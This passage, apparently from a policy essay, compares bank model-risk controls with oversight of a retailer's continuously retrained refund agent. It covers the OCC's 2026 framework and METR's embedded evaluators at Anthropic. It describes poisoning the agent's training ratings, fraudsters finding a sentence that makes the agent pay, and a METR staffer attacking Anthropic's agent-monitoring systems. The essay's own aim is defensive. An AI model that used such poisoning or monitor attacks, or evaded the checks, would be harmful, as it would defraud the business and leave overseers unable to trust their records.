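Outcome audits transfer better, because an auditor can compare what happens to different people without knowing why. The retailer could write 500 test requests in two styles, one in fluent English and one with mistakes typical of someone still learning the language, and have software run the test every night. If the agent approved 60 percent of the fluent requests and 51 percent of the others, the ratio would be 0.85, below the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax used for Upstart, and would prompt a search for a better version.

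Comparing approval rates alone would miss some unequal treatment. The agent might approve two groups equally often but make one send twice as many messages. Auditors should also compare delays, the number of questions and how often the agent passes a case to staff. They need to check real conversations too, since invented ones may leave out what causes the difference.

Validators can't independently review a new version every night, so they have to test the process that produces the versions. They could feed the training software 30 nights of invented ratings from customers who reward only refunds, and check whether the update budget stops the drift. They could then simulate fraud by having 20 of a night's 100 ratings come from an organized group that gives five stars whenever the agent believes a false claim. The group would control a fifth of that night's training signal.

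Validators should also attack the monitoring system, because all the retailer's other checks rely on that system's records. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Validators also need the authority to hold up a release, as they can in a bank. When releases are automatic, there may be no meeting at which to object, so the retailer should give validators the technical means to stop the nightly training themselves. The team that runs the agent should not be able to restart the training alone.

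### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

Bank regulators have begun to adapt their methods to agents. On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners assess how national banks use AI in ordinary business, including lending decisions and customer service. The OCC notes that its model risk guidance already applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. It fills part of the gap that regulators left in April.

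Controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A bank may sort its uses of AI into risk tiers based less on technical sophistication than on their potential consequences, how much authority the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee the system. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank running the refund agent could therefore put it in a higher tier than a more capable model that only suggested replies to staff.

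Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors a bank could consider, including whether an action is reversible and what the system has permission to do. It also distinguishes a human "in the loop," who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop," who watches and can step in. The refund agent has a human in the loop for refunds above $200. Below that amount, it would have a human on the loop only if staff could stop payments in time.

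According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess a system and document its permitted uses again after a material change. The framework sets no prescriptive requirements, so the bank would have to judge whether each nightly update was material. The agent could change completely without a new assessment if the bank treated no update as material, but staff would have to repeat the work every day if it treated every update as material. An update budget would avoid both extremes by basing reassessment on the total change since the last approval.

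The OCC takes account of models that update continuously. Morrison Foerster reports that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work to how quickly a system changes. A bank could use this flexibility to check more often, but also to justify less independent checks. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm, which a random sample of 50 cases a day would miss.

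The OCC says its framework creates no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). It may still influence banks, because they know that the examiners who review their files will have read it. Banks typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026).

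In August 2026, Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, argued that excluding agentic AI from the April guidance left banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems themselves. It asked regulators to reverse the exclusion (Better Markets, 2026). The November framework covers agentic AI, but the April guidance still excludes it.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's three criticisms of the new text. The group said the OCC had not addressed the risk that AI models refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. It also said the framework left out the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

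The charge of inconsistency has some support. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and says banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk. Yet in Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC also suggests that boards and senior managers may establish one. This suggestion shows that the OCC did not ignore boards, although saying what a board "may" do is weaker than saying it is responsible.

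The OCC says that AI does not change a bank's legal duties, so a lender that refuses credit must still give specific reasons. But the framework contains little guidance for examiners on how to judge those reasons if an agent writes them. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, along with independent audits of lending models. The audits may be more useful, because an agent could satisfy a rule on explanations by giving a plausible reason that had no effect on its decision.

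### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced an arrangement with METR that it compared to resident bank examination. Six METR employees now work in its offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic writes that they need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Expertise and independence are two of the three parts of effective challenge in banking. The third is the standing to force changes, and the evaluator METR has no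 legal power to do that.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check the reasoning.

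METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In May, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version. An evaluator can apparently influence a company without legal power, at least when the company wants its approval.

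That dependence can also limit what an assessor publishes. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a trial assessment of several companies, METR writes that it relies on strong working relationships with them, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or particularly relevant to its main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions.

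Access alone doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. When an agent keeps learning, evaluators can repeat a test only if the company has saved the version they tested, so their contracts should require the company to save it.

An outside auditor could choose 100 entries from the decision log each month, replay them on the stored versions and compare the results with what the retailer reported. The auditor should choose the entries, because the retailer could otherwise pick its best decisions. Placing an examiner in the retailer's office would be excessive.

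### Objections

One objection is that lending controls are too slow. Banks built them for models that change a few times a year, while Cursor's coding agent can change several times a day. A company that waited for human approval of each change could lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

But frequent updates don't always help much. The refund agent gets about 100 ratings a night. If individual ratings typically vary by 1.2 stars, chance alone can move the nightly average by about 0.24 stars either way. Averaging a week's 700 ratings would reduce that to about 0.09. By retraining weekly, the retailer could give its staff six more days to check each version while losing little useful information.

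The objection is stronger during an attack. If fraudsters find a sentence that makes the agent pay, waiting a week could be expensive. The retailer could let staff cut the agent's spending limit or disable a tool immediately, while requiring approval for any change that gives the agent more power.

Another objection is that agents do too many different things. An article in American Banker points out that the 2011 guidance suited models that had defined inputs and a numerical output, and that a bank could fully understand before using. Vendors now update the most advanced models continuously, and people use them for tasks their developers never anticipated. No set of 2,000 test requests could cover everything such a model might do.

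The retailer doesn't need to test everything the agent might write, because the agent can move money only through the refund tool, which accepts an order number, an amount and a card. Software can check each of those, whatever the agent has written. This approach works less well against harm that comes from words alone, such as a false promise or dangerous advice, and even less well for an agent with a web browser and a general instruction to get things done. The controls therefore suit agents with narrow permissions best, which is one reason to keep permissions narrow.

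The most serious objection is that METR has less power over Anthropic than examiners have over a bank, which can't ask them to leave because it dislikes their findings. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not truly independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. It cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the details, but the terms described in October do not resolve the objection about authority.

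Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute think tank, draws a similar lesson from finance, arguing that industry bodies can play a narrow role in supervising AI but can't replace public oversight.

Even bank examiners' powers are disputed. In December 2025, New York and 15 other states opposed a proposed federal rule that would define unsafe or unsound practices and govern the formal warnings examiners give banks. *Letter in Opposition to Proposed Rule on Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (New York Attorney General's office, 2025) called active supervision a vital tool for protecting financial markets.

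Contracts can give evaluators some of the authority they lack. An AI company could agree to pause training when an evaluator raises a serious objection, to give a year's notice before ending the evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator say publicly that it has been asked to leave. These terms would make it harder to ignore or dismiss an evaluator, but a company could still refuse to sign them, and one with a lot to hide would have a strong reason to refuse.

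A company also has a stronger reason to install controls if it must pay for the harm its agent causes. The retailer pays for excessive refunds itself, so it would probably want an update budget even if no law required one. It has less reason to look for customers whom the agent wrongly refused. Better Markets argues that lawmakers should settle who is liable for autonomous systems before those systems become entrenched.
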